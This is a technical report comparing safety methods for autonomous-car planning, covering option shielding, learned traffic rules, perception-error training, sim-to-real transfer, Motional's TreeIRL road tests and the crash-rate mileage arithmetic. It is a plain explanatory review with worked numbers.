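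P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o))]

Here a is the action that the option takes in state s, s′ is the next state, and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. E averages over the possible actions and next states. The formula counts only the safety of the current step if the option ends, and multiplies it by the safety of the steps that follow if the option continues.

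For example, an option that always lasts three steps might have safety probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. Multiplying backwards from the last step gives 0.90 for that step, 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 for the last two, and 0.99 × 0.855 ≈ 0.846 for the whole option. A one-step shield would check only the first step and rate the option at 0.99.

Computing the average exactly would take a model of how the world changes. The critic avoids this by learning from the states that the car actually reaches. After each step it forms a target

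y = P(safe | s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · estimate for s′)

and moves its estimate for s a fraction of the way towards y. Suppose the estimate for s is 0.5, the current step is perfectly safe, the option continues, and the estimate for the next state is 0.2. The target is then 0.2, and with a step size of 0.1 the new estimate is 0.47. Over many drives, the low values near a danger spread back to the places where the option could still have been avoided.

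Ascari and colleagues prove that the formula has exactly one solution, and that applying it repeatedly reaches this solution within N rounds if no option lasts longer than N steps. WiseMove's one-second timeout would satisfy this condition with N = 10. The proof assumes a finite number of states and exact averages, so it doesn't establish how accurate a neural critic is.

The critic's estimates do not depend on the high-level policy, so engineers can train it in advance on drives from any such policy. Retraining a manoeuvre network, however, would make the old estimates unreliable, because it changes how that option controls the car.

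The shield then multiplies the high-level policy's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It blocks an option completely only if the safety estimate is zero. If the policy gives option A 70% and option B 30%, and their safety estimates are 0.2 and 0.99, the new probabilities are about 32% and 68%. The shield would still choose A almost a third of the time, although A is estimated to break a rule in four cases out of five. If both options had a safety estimate of 0.2, the probabilities would stay at 70% and 30%.

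### Results on a simulated town grid

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated town made of square cells. The car moves one cell at a time, and each of its four options takes it to the next intersection in one direction. It earns a reward only for reaching the goal. In half of the drives, school is in session and pedestrians occupy the shortest route. The large map, 43 by 43 cells, also contains a forbidden military zone, so the safe route is a long detour. On a smaller map of 23 by 23 cells, the car has a 30% chance of repeating its previous action regardless of what it chooses, so it may brake or turn too late.

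The group trained each method ten times for 500,000 steps and counted every violation during training. The table shows how much lower the count was with option shielding:

| Map | Compared with | Critic learns during training | Critic trained in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options without a safety mechanism | 87% fewer | Almost no violations |
| Large | Options with an automatically adjusted penalty | 83% fewer | Almost no violations |
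| Small | Options with an automatically adjusted penalty | 80% fewer | 99% fewer |
| Small | Options with a fixed penalty | 79% fewer | 99% fewer |
| Small | Single actions with a one-step shield | 75% fewer | 98% fewer |

The shielded policies also learned to reach the goal about as well as the best of the others. On the large map, the car with the one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal. On the small map, the car solved the task with either kind of shield, so that comparison is the clearest evidence that judging whole options helps.

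A critic trained in advance needs experience from an earlier phase, in which the car may break rules, so the figures for a critic that learns during training are the fairer comparison. That critic still allows many violations. In tuning runs on the large map, the version with an adjusted penalty broke rules about 770 times, and an 83% reduction would leave about 130.

The setting is also far simpler than a real road. The sensors make no errors, and Ascari and colleagues assume the rules are correct and supply the options by hand. The logic program treats stopping as safe in every situation, which would be wrong on a motorway. Ascari and colleagues name the CARLA driving simulator as a natural next test.

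### Rules learned from driving logs

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield in a more realistic simulation, using the CARLA-based benchmark Bench2Drive. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model for images and text, drives the car. About once a second, it processes the front camera view and chooses one of four commands: accelerate, coast, brake or emergency stop.

A search program found the shield's rule by looking for a formula in signal temporal logic that recorded human drives satisfy and unsafe versions of those drives break. The researchers made the unsafe versions by altering the recordings, for instance to add speeding, tailgating or running a red light. The resulting rule requires the car to stop at red lights, keep a minimum distance and time to collision, and obey speed limits that depend on the lane.

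For each command, the shield predicts the next five steps and calculates the robustness, the margin by which the car would satisfy or break the rule. If the driver's command would break the rule and another road user is close, the shield substitutes the command with the highest robustness. A further setting gives some weight to the driver's own preference:

| | Shield off | Strict shield | Shield with a preference weight of 0.3 |
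|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Red-light violations | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Average share of the route completed | 69.2% | 67.2% | 67.8% |
| Routes completed | 32 | 30 | 31 |
| Driving score (out of 100) | 62.96 | 65.61 | 66.20 |
| Commands replaced | 0 | 7,784 | 8,552 |

The strict shield probably does reduce collisions, since a split as uneven as 14 and 4 would occur only about 3% of the time if it had no effect. The size of the improvement is less certain. There were nine collisions with preference weights of 0.2 and 0.5 but only four with a weight of 0.3, which suggests that chance affects the counts a good deal. The counts are also inconsistent, because collisions and red-light violations without the shield add up to 27, but the reported total of all infractions is 20.

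The car lost little progress. Its average route completion fell by two percentage points, and it completed two fewer routes. But the strict shield replaced almost 780 commands for every collision it prevented, so it interfered far more often than necessary.

The guarantee covers only the learned rule and the predicted steps. If all four commands break the rule, the shield picks the least bad one. The shield can also miss hazards outside the area it checks. In a related test with robots moving among people, an early version checked only the space in front of the robot at the next step. People crossing from the side accounted for 65% of the remaining collisions. Nukapotula and colleagues then extended the check to every direction and to all five predicted steps.

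### Shields and tree search compared

| Method | What the designer must know | What it guarantees | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set (Alshiekh and colleagues) | Everything the surroundings could do | No violation, if the model is right and the car starts in the safe set | Depends on how cautious the model is |
| Probability threshold (Bouton and colleagues) | The probability of every change in traffic | After each permitted action, a sufficiently safe way to continue exists | From a quarter faster to half as slow again |
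| Braking criterion (De Cooman and Suykens) | Gaps, speeds and a common braking limit | The car can stop behind the vehicle ahead | Not measured |
| Option shielding (Ascari and colleagues) | One-step safety rules and experience with each option | None for a learned critic | Little, on a grid |
| Learned rule (Nukapotula and colleagues) | Recorded driving and a short prediction | None if every command breaks the rule | Two percentage points of the route |
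| Tree search (Paxton and colleagues, WiseMove) | A simulator of all other road users | None with a limited number of simulations | Not measured separately |

Stronger guarantees require more knowledge about other road users. Tree search needs a detailed simulator and gives no guarantee, but it can weigh progress against risk and find a sequence such as slowing down before changing lane. A shield only removes choices, so the policy must still find a good one among those left.

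A car could use both. The braking criterion could be added to WiseMove's preconditions, so that the search would simulate only options that pass the check. Since preconditions do not restrain a manoeuvre network once its option is running, the program would also have to limit each command, as De Cooman and Suykens do. For cross traffic, it would need a different check, such as a probability threshold.

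No shield can keep a car safe if it starts outside the safe set, and the trapped cars in Paxton and colleagues' tests may have started there. An emergency option with harder braking would enlarge that set. At 4 m/s², the hardest braking in Bouton and colleagues' experiments, a car stops from 25 mph in less than 16 metres instead of 31.

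## What happens when the car's perception is wrong?

The preconditions, the monitor and the tree search all work from a scene description that lists the position and speed of each nearby vehicle. If the description leaves out a car, even a correctly written rule can permit a collision.

The 2019 WiseMove tests could not show how perception errors affect driving, because Lee and colleagues gave the ego vehicle error-free observations. On a real road, sensors can miss a car behind a parked van, detect a car that isn't there, or measure a car's speed incorrectly.

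### One missed car, step by step

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting in the stop region, 3 metres short of the intersection. A car on the cross road stopped first and is about to go, but the ego vehicle's sensors miss it.

| Part of the design | If the sensors detect the car | If they miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions | `highest_priority` is false, and `intersection_is_clear` turns false when the other car enters | Both are true |
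| Preconditions | KeepLane and Wait are available | The same |
| Network for Wait | Its target speed is zero | Its target speed is the speed limit |
| Tree search | Simulations that enter too early end with a penalty | Simulations that enter cross an empty road and earn the full reward |
| Monitor | It reports a violation if the ego vehicle enters before its turn | It reports nothing |

The preconditions do not help, because none of the examples Lee and colleagues give checks whether the intersection is clear. Even Wait, the cautious option, now sends the car forward, since its target speed depends on `highest_priority`. If the other car is also 3 metres from the intersection and both accelerate at 2 m/s², they enter it together about 1.7 seconds later.

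More simulations would not help either, because they all start from the same incomplete list. A planner that compares the worst 5% of outcomes would also choose to go, since no simulated outcome includes a crash.

If the sensors report a car that does not exist, and that car seems to have been waiting longer than the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle never gets priority and the drive times out. If the false report lasts just one step while the ego vehicle is crossing, the monitor records a violation of `G(in_intersection => intersection_is_clear)`.

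The ego vehicle could also take another car's turn after a brief gap in detection. If real sensors lost a waiting car for a moment and then listed it as a new one, WiseMove would restart its count of that car's waiting time.

### From WiseMove to WiseSim

The Waterloo group measured the effect of such errors by training a policy in WiseMove and testing it in WiseSim, a much more realistic simulator. *Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Balakrishnan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment, which was also the subject of Balakrishnan's master's thesis.

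The University of Waterloo group built WiseSim, a simulator that can reproduce detection delays, hidden objects and the limited range of a car's sensors. It is built on Unreal Engine, software for making video games. It simulates the cameras and laser scanners on the group's Lincoln sedan, and models the car with 14 degrees of freedom, including its suspension and hybrid engine. The car's own driving software runs inside the simulation. WiseSim takes a lot of computing, so the group trained the policy in the faster, two-dimensional WiseMove.

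A policy usually does worse in a new simulator than in the one where it was trained. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that perception errors contributed more to this drop in performance than any other difference between the two simulators. Training on perfect observations had never exposed the policy to undetected cars or wrong speeds.

Balakrishnan and colleagues added perception errors to the training in WiseMove. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the general technique, in which a perception error model distorts the simulated scene before the planner receives it. Researchers can then study the effect of sensing errors without simulating the sensors. Balakrishnan and colleagues call their own error model naive, but the policy trained with it did better in WiseSim than a carefully constructed rule-based policy.

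Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training, improved the policy further. A policy trained with only one level of sensor error may depend on that exact level. If the level changes from drive to drive, the policy has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range, and that range is more likely to include the conditions in the new simulator.

The final policy reduced failures due to perception errors from 10% to 2.75%. That is still about one drive in 36, and it excludes failures with other causes. The test took place in the WiseSim simulator, so it shows only how well the policy handles simulated sensor errors. Balakrishnan recommends testing more driving scenarios with fewer constraints.

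*Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020) found a similar benefit from domain randomisation with real robots. A policy trained with it drove almost as well in reality as in simulation, though it tended to drift into the left lane in sharp turns before returning. A policy trained without it did noticeably worse and usually made more serious mistakes.

### Were the search and the rule checks running?

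The abstracts of the thesis and the 2021 paper credit the improvement to the error model and domain randomisation, and mention neither tree search nor logic checks. In the WiseMove code, the search is a separate program, and users can test the high-level policy without it. Lee's *WiseMove Release (TOMAC-init)* also keeps the code for the transfer experiment apart from the code that reproduces the 2019 results. The group therefore probably tested the learned policy without the search, but the evidence is inconclusive, and there is even less evidence about the logic checks. The fall to 2.75% supports training with sensor errors, but it isn't evidence for the complete design.

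Adding the search could even make such a policy less safe. Suppose the policy has learned to wait where sensors often miss cars. A search that starts from the reported scene simulates an empty road, and its results gradually outweigh the policy's preference for waiting. To avoid this, the search would have to start some simulations with a car that the sensors might have missed. Hoel and colleagues' program does something similar with the hidden settings of other drivers, but only for vehicles that the truck has detected.

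### Why the policy relied less on measured speed

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the learned policy relied much less on velocity than the rule-based policy did, because velocity measurements in WiseSim are unreliable.

A simple calculation shows why this makes sense. Suppose that the speeds of approaching cars average 6 m/s with a standard deviation of 3 m/s, and that the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 3 m/s. If both follow a normal distribution and are independent, the best estimate of a car's true speed is

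estimate = average + w · (measurement − average), with w = 3² / (3² + 3²) = 0.5

If the measured speed is 10 m/s, the estimated true speed is therefore only 8 m/s. If the standard deviation of the error were 1 m/s, *w* would be 0.9 and the estimate would be 9.6 m/s. Noisier measurements should affect the decision less.

Training can teach a network to do this without anyone writing down the formula. The reward depends on what the other car does, so a network that relies too heavily on a noisy speed measurement makes poor predictions, which training corrects. This works only if the training includes the noise. If the measurements are perfect during training, *w* is 1, and the network does not learn to discount them.

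A hand-written rule can easily rely too heavily on the measurement. Suppose the ego vehicle needs 3.7 seconds to clear the intersection from a standstill, and a car that will not stop is 20 metres away, travelling at 8 m/s, so it will arrive in 2.5 seconds. If the sensors report 4 m/s, the rule calculates an arrival time of five seconds and allows the ego vehicle to go.

### Turning the network into a decision tree

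To find out what the policy had learned, Balakrishnan distilled it into a decision tree, which makes each decision through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether another car is closer than a certain distance. In distillation, a program records what the network chooses in many situations and fits a simpler model that makes the same choices as often as possible.

The result was a rule-based policy that people can read. It combines some of the advantages that Ilievski and colleagues saw in the two approaches, because training finds the rules and an engineer can still trace each decision. But a tree usually only approximates the network. If each decision independently had a 98% chance of matching the network's, the tree would match all 20 decisions in only about two thirds of drives. Engineers who want to rely on the readable rules should therefore let the tree drive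 the car and test it separately from the network.

Balakrishnan also concludes that writing rules by hand to handle perception errors efficiently is not trivial. One simple rule is to go only after the intersection has looked clear for several sensor readings in a row. Suppose the sensors miss a real car in 10% of readings and report a nonexistent one in another 10%, independently each time. Requiring three clear readings cuts the chance of missing a real car from 10% to 0.1%, but an empty intersection then passes the test only 73% of the time. With ten readings, it passes only 35% of the time. The rule also fails if the readings share a cause of error, such as a van that hides a car from the sensors in every reading.

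### From simulation to a real van

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) moved learned policies from the CARLA simulator to a full-size electric Ford van without further training on the road. Their main policy, DriveVLM-RL, learned from rewards based partly on a vision-language model's assessment of danger. The vision-language model is used only during training.

In CARLA, the policy receives a perfect top-down map of its surroundings. On the van, a program builds this map from a single front camera. A neural network labels each pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. The program then projects the labels onto the ground, treating it as flat. The policy outputs a desired speed and curvature, and a conventional controller turns these into pedal and steering commands.

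The camera's map was poor. Huang and colleagues compared it with the perfect map in 200 simulated scenes, dividing the area the two maps shared by the area either covered. The result was 0.35 for the road but below 0.01 for vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, so the camera's map almost never put a vehicle in exactly the right place. A proposition such as `intersection_is_clear`, computed from this map, would often be wrong.

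Like the Waterloo group, Huang and colleagues prepared the policy by training it with errors. It first learned the new controls with the perfect map for a million steps, then trained with the camera's map for another 500,000. They tested several versions on ten simulated routes:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Perfect map, original controls | 57% |
| Perfect map, new controls | 37% |
| Camera's map, new controls, trained with both | 27% |
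| Camera's map, original controls, no extra training | 20% |

The last two figures are 8 and 6 successes in 30 drives, so the benefit of the extra training could be due to chance. The fully trained version's 22 failures were 9 collisions and 13 red-light violations. Huang and colleagues attribute both kinds to the noisier map. A monitor that read the traffic lights from the same map would probably have missed many of the red-light violations too.

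On the road, they tried each task 20 times with DriveVLM-RL and with VLM-RL, an earlier policy trained with a simpler reward:

| Task | DriveVLM-RL: successes | VLM-RL: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a car | 18 | 14 |
| Pass a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stop at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian near the crossing | 15 | 2 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 of DriveVLM-RL's 20 attempts and 16 of VLM-RL's. Both policies used the same camera and map-building program, so the difference probably comes from what they had learned in simulation.

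The success rates are higher than in simulation because the tasks were much easier. The van drove at up to 15 km/h on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin, all on one day in December 2025. The simulated routes had dense traffic and traffic lights. In simulated towns where the policy had not trained, it succeeded on at most 10% of routes, even with the perfect map. Better perception alone would therefore not make the policy drive well in a new place.

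Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the policy can lose on the real vehicle. One part of the loss depends on *d*, the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has in the simulated and the real observations:

loss ≤ 2 · R_max · d / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward per step, and γ is 0.98 in training. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 50, but the formula's limit on the loss is 5,000 · *d*. This limit guarantees nothing unless *d* is below 0.01, which would require the simulated camera's maps to be almost indistinguishable from the real ones. It also applies only to average reward, so it does not rule out rare collisions.

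The van had a separate safety layer that could brake or limit the policy's commands. One of the layer's checks measured the distance from the lane centre using the same camera-derived map as the policy, so a single error in the map could cause errors in both. The safety driver did not depend on the map.

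## Does tree search work on real roads?

In 2025, the driverless-car company Motional used a tree search to control a car's speed in Las Vegas traffic. Tomov and colleagues describe their planner, TreeIRL, as the first MCTS planner to drive on public roads. They compared four planners over 536 miles, always with a safety driver behind the wheel, and TreeIRL drove 268 of those miles. Its search is much simpler than the one Paxton and colleagues designed, which partly explains why it was fast enough for a real car.

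### From 400 simulations to one trajectory

TreeIRL controls only the car's speed, while the car follows the centre of its lane. For every half second of simulated time, the search picks a jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 m/s³. Looking eight seconds ahead takes 16 choices, which gives about 150 billion (5¹⁶) possible sequences, and the program runs 400 simulations to search them.

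Each simulated state contains the position, speed and acceleration of the ego vehicle and of the vehicle ahead, as well as the speed limit and the point that the ego vehicle must not pass, such as a red light. A separate network predicts where the other vehicles will be. The "vehicle ahead" at any simulated moment is the nearest one predicted to be within 2 metres of the ego vehicle's path. If the network predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in, that car becomes the vehicle ahead a few seconds into the simulation, and the search can find that braking early gives a better result.

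Tomov and colleagues wrote the search's reward function by hand. It penalises jerk, acceleration, deviating from the speed limit, getting too close to the vehicle ahead and colliding with it. Unlike WiseMove's, the collision penalty grows with the square of the relative speed, so it is 16 times as large at 4 m/s as at 1 m/s.

TreeIRL takes up to 100 whole trajectories from the tree, rather than a single best action. It follows the most visited branches first, collects their end points, and extends each trajectory to eight seconds. If half of the simulations began with gentle braking, that branch could fill most of the list. The search thus determines roughly what the car should do, such as slow down, but not the exact trajectory.

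A scoring network then gives each candidate a number *z* for how human-like it is, and the car follows the one with the highest score. Tomov and colleagues trained this network on 1,360 hours of expert human driving. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from people's behaviour what they are aiming for. In each recorded situation, the correct answer is the candidate closest to what the human driver did, excluding any that would have hit another road user. The network assigns it the probability

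P = exp(z) / Σ exp(z′)

where the sum is over all the candidates. Training reduces

loss = −(1 − P)ᶠ · ln P

where *f* is a constant that makes training concentrate on the situations the network gets wrong. With *f* = 2, for example, a situation with P = 0.9 contributes only 0.001 to the loss, while one with P = 0.2 contributes about 1.03.

To avoid collisions, TreeIRL relies on its search rarely visiting branches that end in one and on its scoring network having learned to avoid them. Tomov and colleagues don't describe a filter that removes candidates ending in a collision.

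### Why the search runs without a learned policy

The planner must produce a new trajectory at least every 100 milliseconds. Tomov and colleagues also trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning and tried it for three tasks: serving as a prior that suggests which of five jerk values to simulate first, running the rollouts, and extending the finished candidates. Without the learned prior, the planner treats all five values equally. The alternative for the rollouts and extensions is the intelligent driver model, a simple formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

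They timed 400 simulations with 100 candidates on a laptop, using a single processor thread, as on the car:

| Prior | Rollouts | Extending the candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Learned policy | Learned policy | 912 ms |
| Equal | Learned policy | Formula | 569 ms |
| Equal | Formula | Learned policy | 151 ms |
| Learned policy | Formula | Formula | 46 ms |
| Equal | Formula | Formula | 10 ms |

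Rollouts take the most time because they run the network at every simulated step. Simulating the full eight seconds once takes 2.21 milliseconds with the network and 0.03 with the formula, so 400 simulations would take 884 and 12 milliseconds, respectively. The measured time for network rollouts is lower because a rollout that starts deep in the tree covers fewer steps.

A search that used the policy only as a prior would have met the time limit, but the policy was also too cautious. Its inputs covered only the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead, so it could not detect a car in the next lane preparing to cut in, and it learned to drive conservatively all the time. Searches that used it had fewer simulated collisions but made less progress. The version Motional put on the road therefore treats all five values equally and uses the formula for everything else.

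In Paxton and colleagues' design, by contrast, a network controls the car at every simulated step. A ten-second simulation needs 100 network calls, so 100 simulations need up to 10,000. At the speed of Motional's policy, about 0.14 milliseconds per call, these calls alone would take 1.4 seconds. The actual time should be lower because the 2017 networks are much smaller and the search reuses stored results, but the car's computer also has to run perception and prediction.

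### What a network gains per simulation

A tree search needs more simulations without a neural network to guide it. Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving*, using a simulated motorway without lanes, where vehicles may drive anywhere across the road's width. Every vehicle runs its own search and chooses from 15 combinations of forward and sideways acceleration. The network learned from earlier searches that used 1,000 simulations per decision.

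Their search scores each action with

score = Q + C₁ · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) + C₂ · P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Unlike Paxton and colleagues' formula, this keeps Kocsis and Szepesvári's bonus alongside the prior, so a low prior cannot permanently exclude an action.

The table gives the average number of collisions in an hour of simulated traffic, over five runs. The first number in each cell is without the network and the second is with it:

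| Simulations per decision | 5,400 vehicles per hour | 9,400 vehicles per hour | 12,000 vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 / 114 | 112 / 121 | 385 / 401 |
| 50 | 27 / 30 | 39 / 44 | 64 / 95 |
| 100 | 7.6 / 0 | 11 / 6.4 | 17 / 10 |
| 200 | 2.6 / 0 | 4.6 / 0 | 9.2 / 0 |
| 500 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

In the lightest traffic, the guided search reached zero collisions with 100 simulations and the unguided one with 500. In denser traffic, the guided search needed 200 and the unguided one 500. The group tested nothing between 200 and 500, so the unguided search may have needed fewer than 500. With very few simulations, the network made the search slightly worse, perhaps because it had learned from much longer searches. Without any search, the network caused 22, 35 and 61 collisions at the three traffic levels.

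These savings are measured in simulations, not time. Even after several improvements, Peridis and colleagues needed 44 milliseconds to compute the network's predictions for the first levels of the tree. Motional's formula-based search could run about 1,750 more simulations in that time. The comparison is rough because the tasks and computers differ, and much of the 44 milliseconds comes from switching between two programming languages. Peridis and colleagues expect a better implementation to be much faster, but they do not report whether their guided search takes less time overall.

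Guiding the search probably matters more when the car has more choices. TreeIRL has five actions at each step and moves along a line, so a simple formula is good enough. Tomov and colleagues expect that a search that also chose steering actions would need far too many simulations with such a formula. Adding lane changes would therefore probably require a learned policy again, and making it fast enough would again be a problem.

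### Collisions in simulation

Before the road tests, Tomov and colleagues ran seven planners through 7,051 scenarios of 20 seconds each, recorded in Las Vegas. They then tested four planners on 134 scenarios in which another car cuts in abruptly at a short distance. The table gives the share of scenarios with a collision that the ego vehicle could have avoided by slowing down:

| Planner | How it works | All scenarios | Difficult cut-ins |
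|---|---|---|---|
| TreeIRL | Tree search, then the scoring network | 1% | 19% |
| Tree search alone | Follows the most visited path in the tree | 1% | 31% |
| DriveIRL | Scores trajectories from a fixed recipe | 1% | 34% |
| DriveIRL-Safe | The same, after a filter removes those that look unsafe | 1% | 16% |
| Gigaflow | Learned by driving among copies of itself | 1% | Not tested |
| Intelligent driver model | The car-following formula | 2% | Not tested |
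| Path-based prediction | Imitates human drivers | 5% | Not tested |

The full set barely distinguishes the best planners, because a collision rate rounded to 1% could mean anywhere from about 35 to 105 collisions. Motional had to rebuild Gigaflow because its code was not public, and the rebuilt version left the road in 11% of scenarios.

On the difficult cut-ins, TreeIRL had clearly fewer collisions than the tree search alone. DriveIRL-Safe had slightly fewer than TreeIRL, but the difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. DriveIRL-Safe also braked less comfortably. The other cars in these simulations repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does, whereas a real driver who cut in too closely might have noticed and moved back.

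### The drives in Las Vegas

Motional then put four planners on Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars. The safety driver took over whenever the car seemed to be driving unsafely. The counts below follow from the miles per takeover that Tomov and colleagues report:

| Planner | Miles | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover | Vehicle ahead | Traffic light | Cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 15 | 17.9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
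| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 15 | 7.7 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 87.9 | 13 | 6.8 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 45 | 1.4 | 25 | 8 | 12 |

TreeIRL drove about 12.5 times as far as DriveIRL between safety takeovers of all kinds. Tomov and colleagues write that its safety was about two orders of magnitude better, but this is true only of failures to keep clear of the vehicle ahead. DriveIRL had 25 of those in 64 miles, and TreeIRL had none in 268.

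Eleven of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers fall outside the three listed categories. Tomov and colleagues do not explain these 11, so it is unclear what most often went wrong with the planner they recommend.

If TreeIRL and the tree search alone had been equally good, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time, so the scoring network probably does help. But the takeovers depend on the safety driver's judgement. When Motional replayed the takeovers in simulation, a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. Tomov and colleagues also do not say whether the drivers knew which planner was in control, and knowing could have affected how soon they stepped in.

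The test team also judged TreeIRL's ride the smoothest, noting discomfort every 2.4 miles, compared with every 1.4 miles for the tree search alone. Measurements from the car were more mixed. An automatic classifier found mild discomfort from braking every 16 miles with TreeIRL, but only once in DriveIRL's 64 miles.

The road tests also exposed a timing problem. A separate program adapts a planner's trajectory to what the car can physically do, and Motional tried a slow, thorough version and a fast, simple one. DriveIRL drove better with the slow version, but the tree search drove better with the fast one. Tomov and colleagues suspect this is because the search treats its previous command as already carried out. For example, if the search commands slightly harder braking, it runs several more times while the slow program is still processing that command, each time as if the car were already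 braking harder. When the slow program finishes, the next command it receives is for a sudden hard brake.

### One lane and one predicted future

TreeIRL cannot decide to change lanes, overtake or steer around an obstacle. If a stopped car blocks its lane, as in Paxton and colleagues' harder tests, it can at best stop behind the car.

The search also considers only the most likely prediction for each vehicle. If a car in the next lane has a 30% chance of cutting in, the most likely prediction is that it stays in its lane, so it stays there in all 400 simulations. TreeIRL replans at least ten times a second and can brake once the prediction changes, but by then it may be too late to brake gently. Tomov and colleagues suggest averaging over several predictions in future work.

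The predicted vehicles do not react to the ego vehicle either. This matters more for merging than for following a car, because a search with fixed predictions would never find a gap that opens only when another driver makes room.

TreeIRL's road tests show that a tree search can run fast enough to control a real car's speed. The tests did not cover learned manoeuvres, a learned policy that guides the search, or rule checks inside the search. TreeIRL has no options or temporal logic. It treats a red light as a point the car must not pass, and no monitor checks rules about the order of events, such as stopping before entering an intersection.

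*An Extended Horizon Tactical Decision-Making for Automated Driving* comes closer to the idea of options, because its search chooses among lane changes, speed changes and stopping. In one test, a slow car was ahead and the left lane was about to end. A planner that looked five seconds ahead overtook and got stuck in the left lane, while the tree search stayed behind the slow car. The tree search has run only in simulation, and the paper lists a test on a real vehicle as future work.

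### How many miles does a crash rate need?

DriveIRL-Safe drove 6.9 miles without a takeover in an earlier test, but over 88 miles it needed one about every 6.8 miles. At that rate, it would complete 6.9 miles without a takeover 36% of the time, so the earlier test was weak evidence of its reliability.

TreeIRL's 268 miles are enough to show that takeovers were fairly frequent, at one every 11 to 32 miles (95% confidence interval). Crashes are too rare to measure over such short distances. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where its cars operate have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.002 per 536 miles. Even a driver with 100 times that crash rate would have about an 82% chance of driving 536 miles without an injury crash.

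To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, the number of miles without a single event must be about 3 divided by the human rate per mile:

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The first two rates come from Waymo's comparison. The last row is a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, as reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Kalra and Paddock concluded in RAND's *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before a car went on sale, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to cover the distance.

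Waymo has since reached such distances by running a taxi service. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about a million times as far as TreeIRL. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human rate. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a similar reduction of 81% over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68%.

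This record is not evidence for the design that Paxton and colleagues proposed, or for TreeIRL. It covers Waymo's complete system, including its sensors and perception software, and a crash rate cannot show how much any one part contributes. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes involving vehicles from Zoox, where the 2017 design originated, but could not calculate a comparable rate because Zoox does not publish its driverless mileage.
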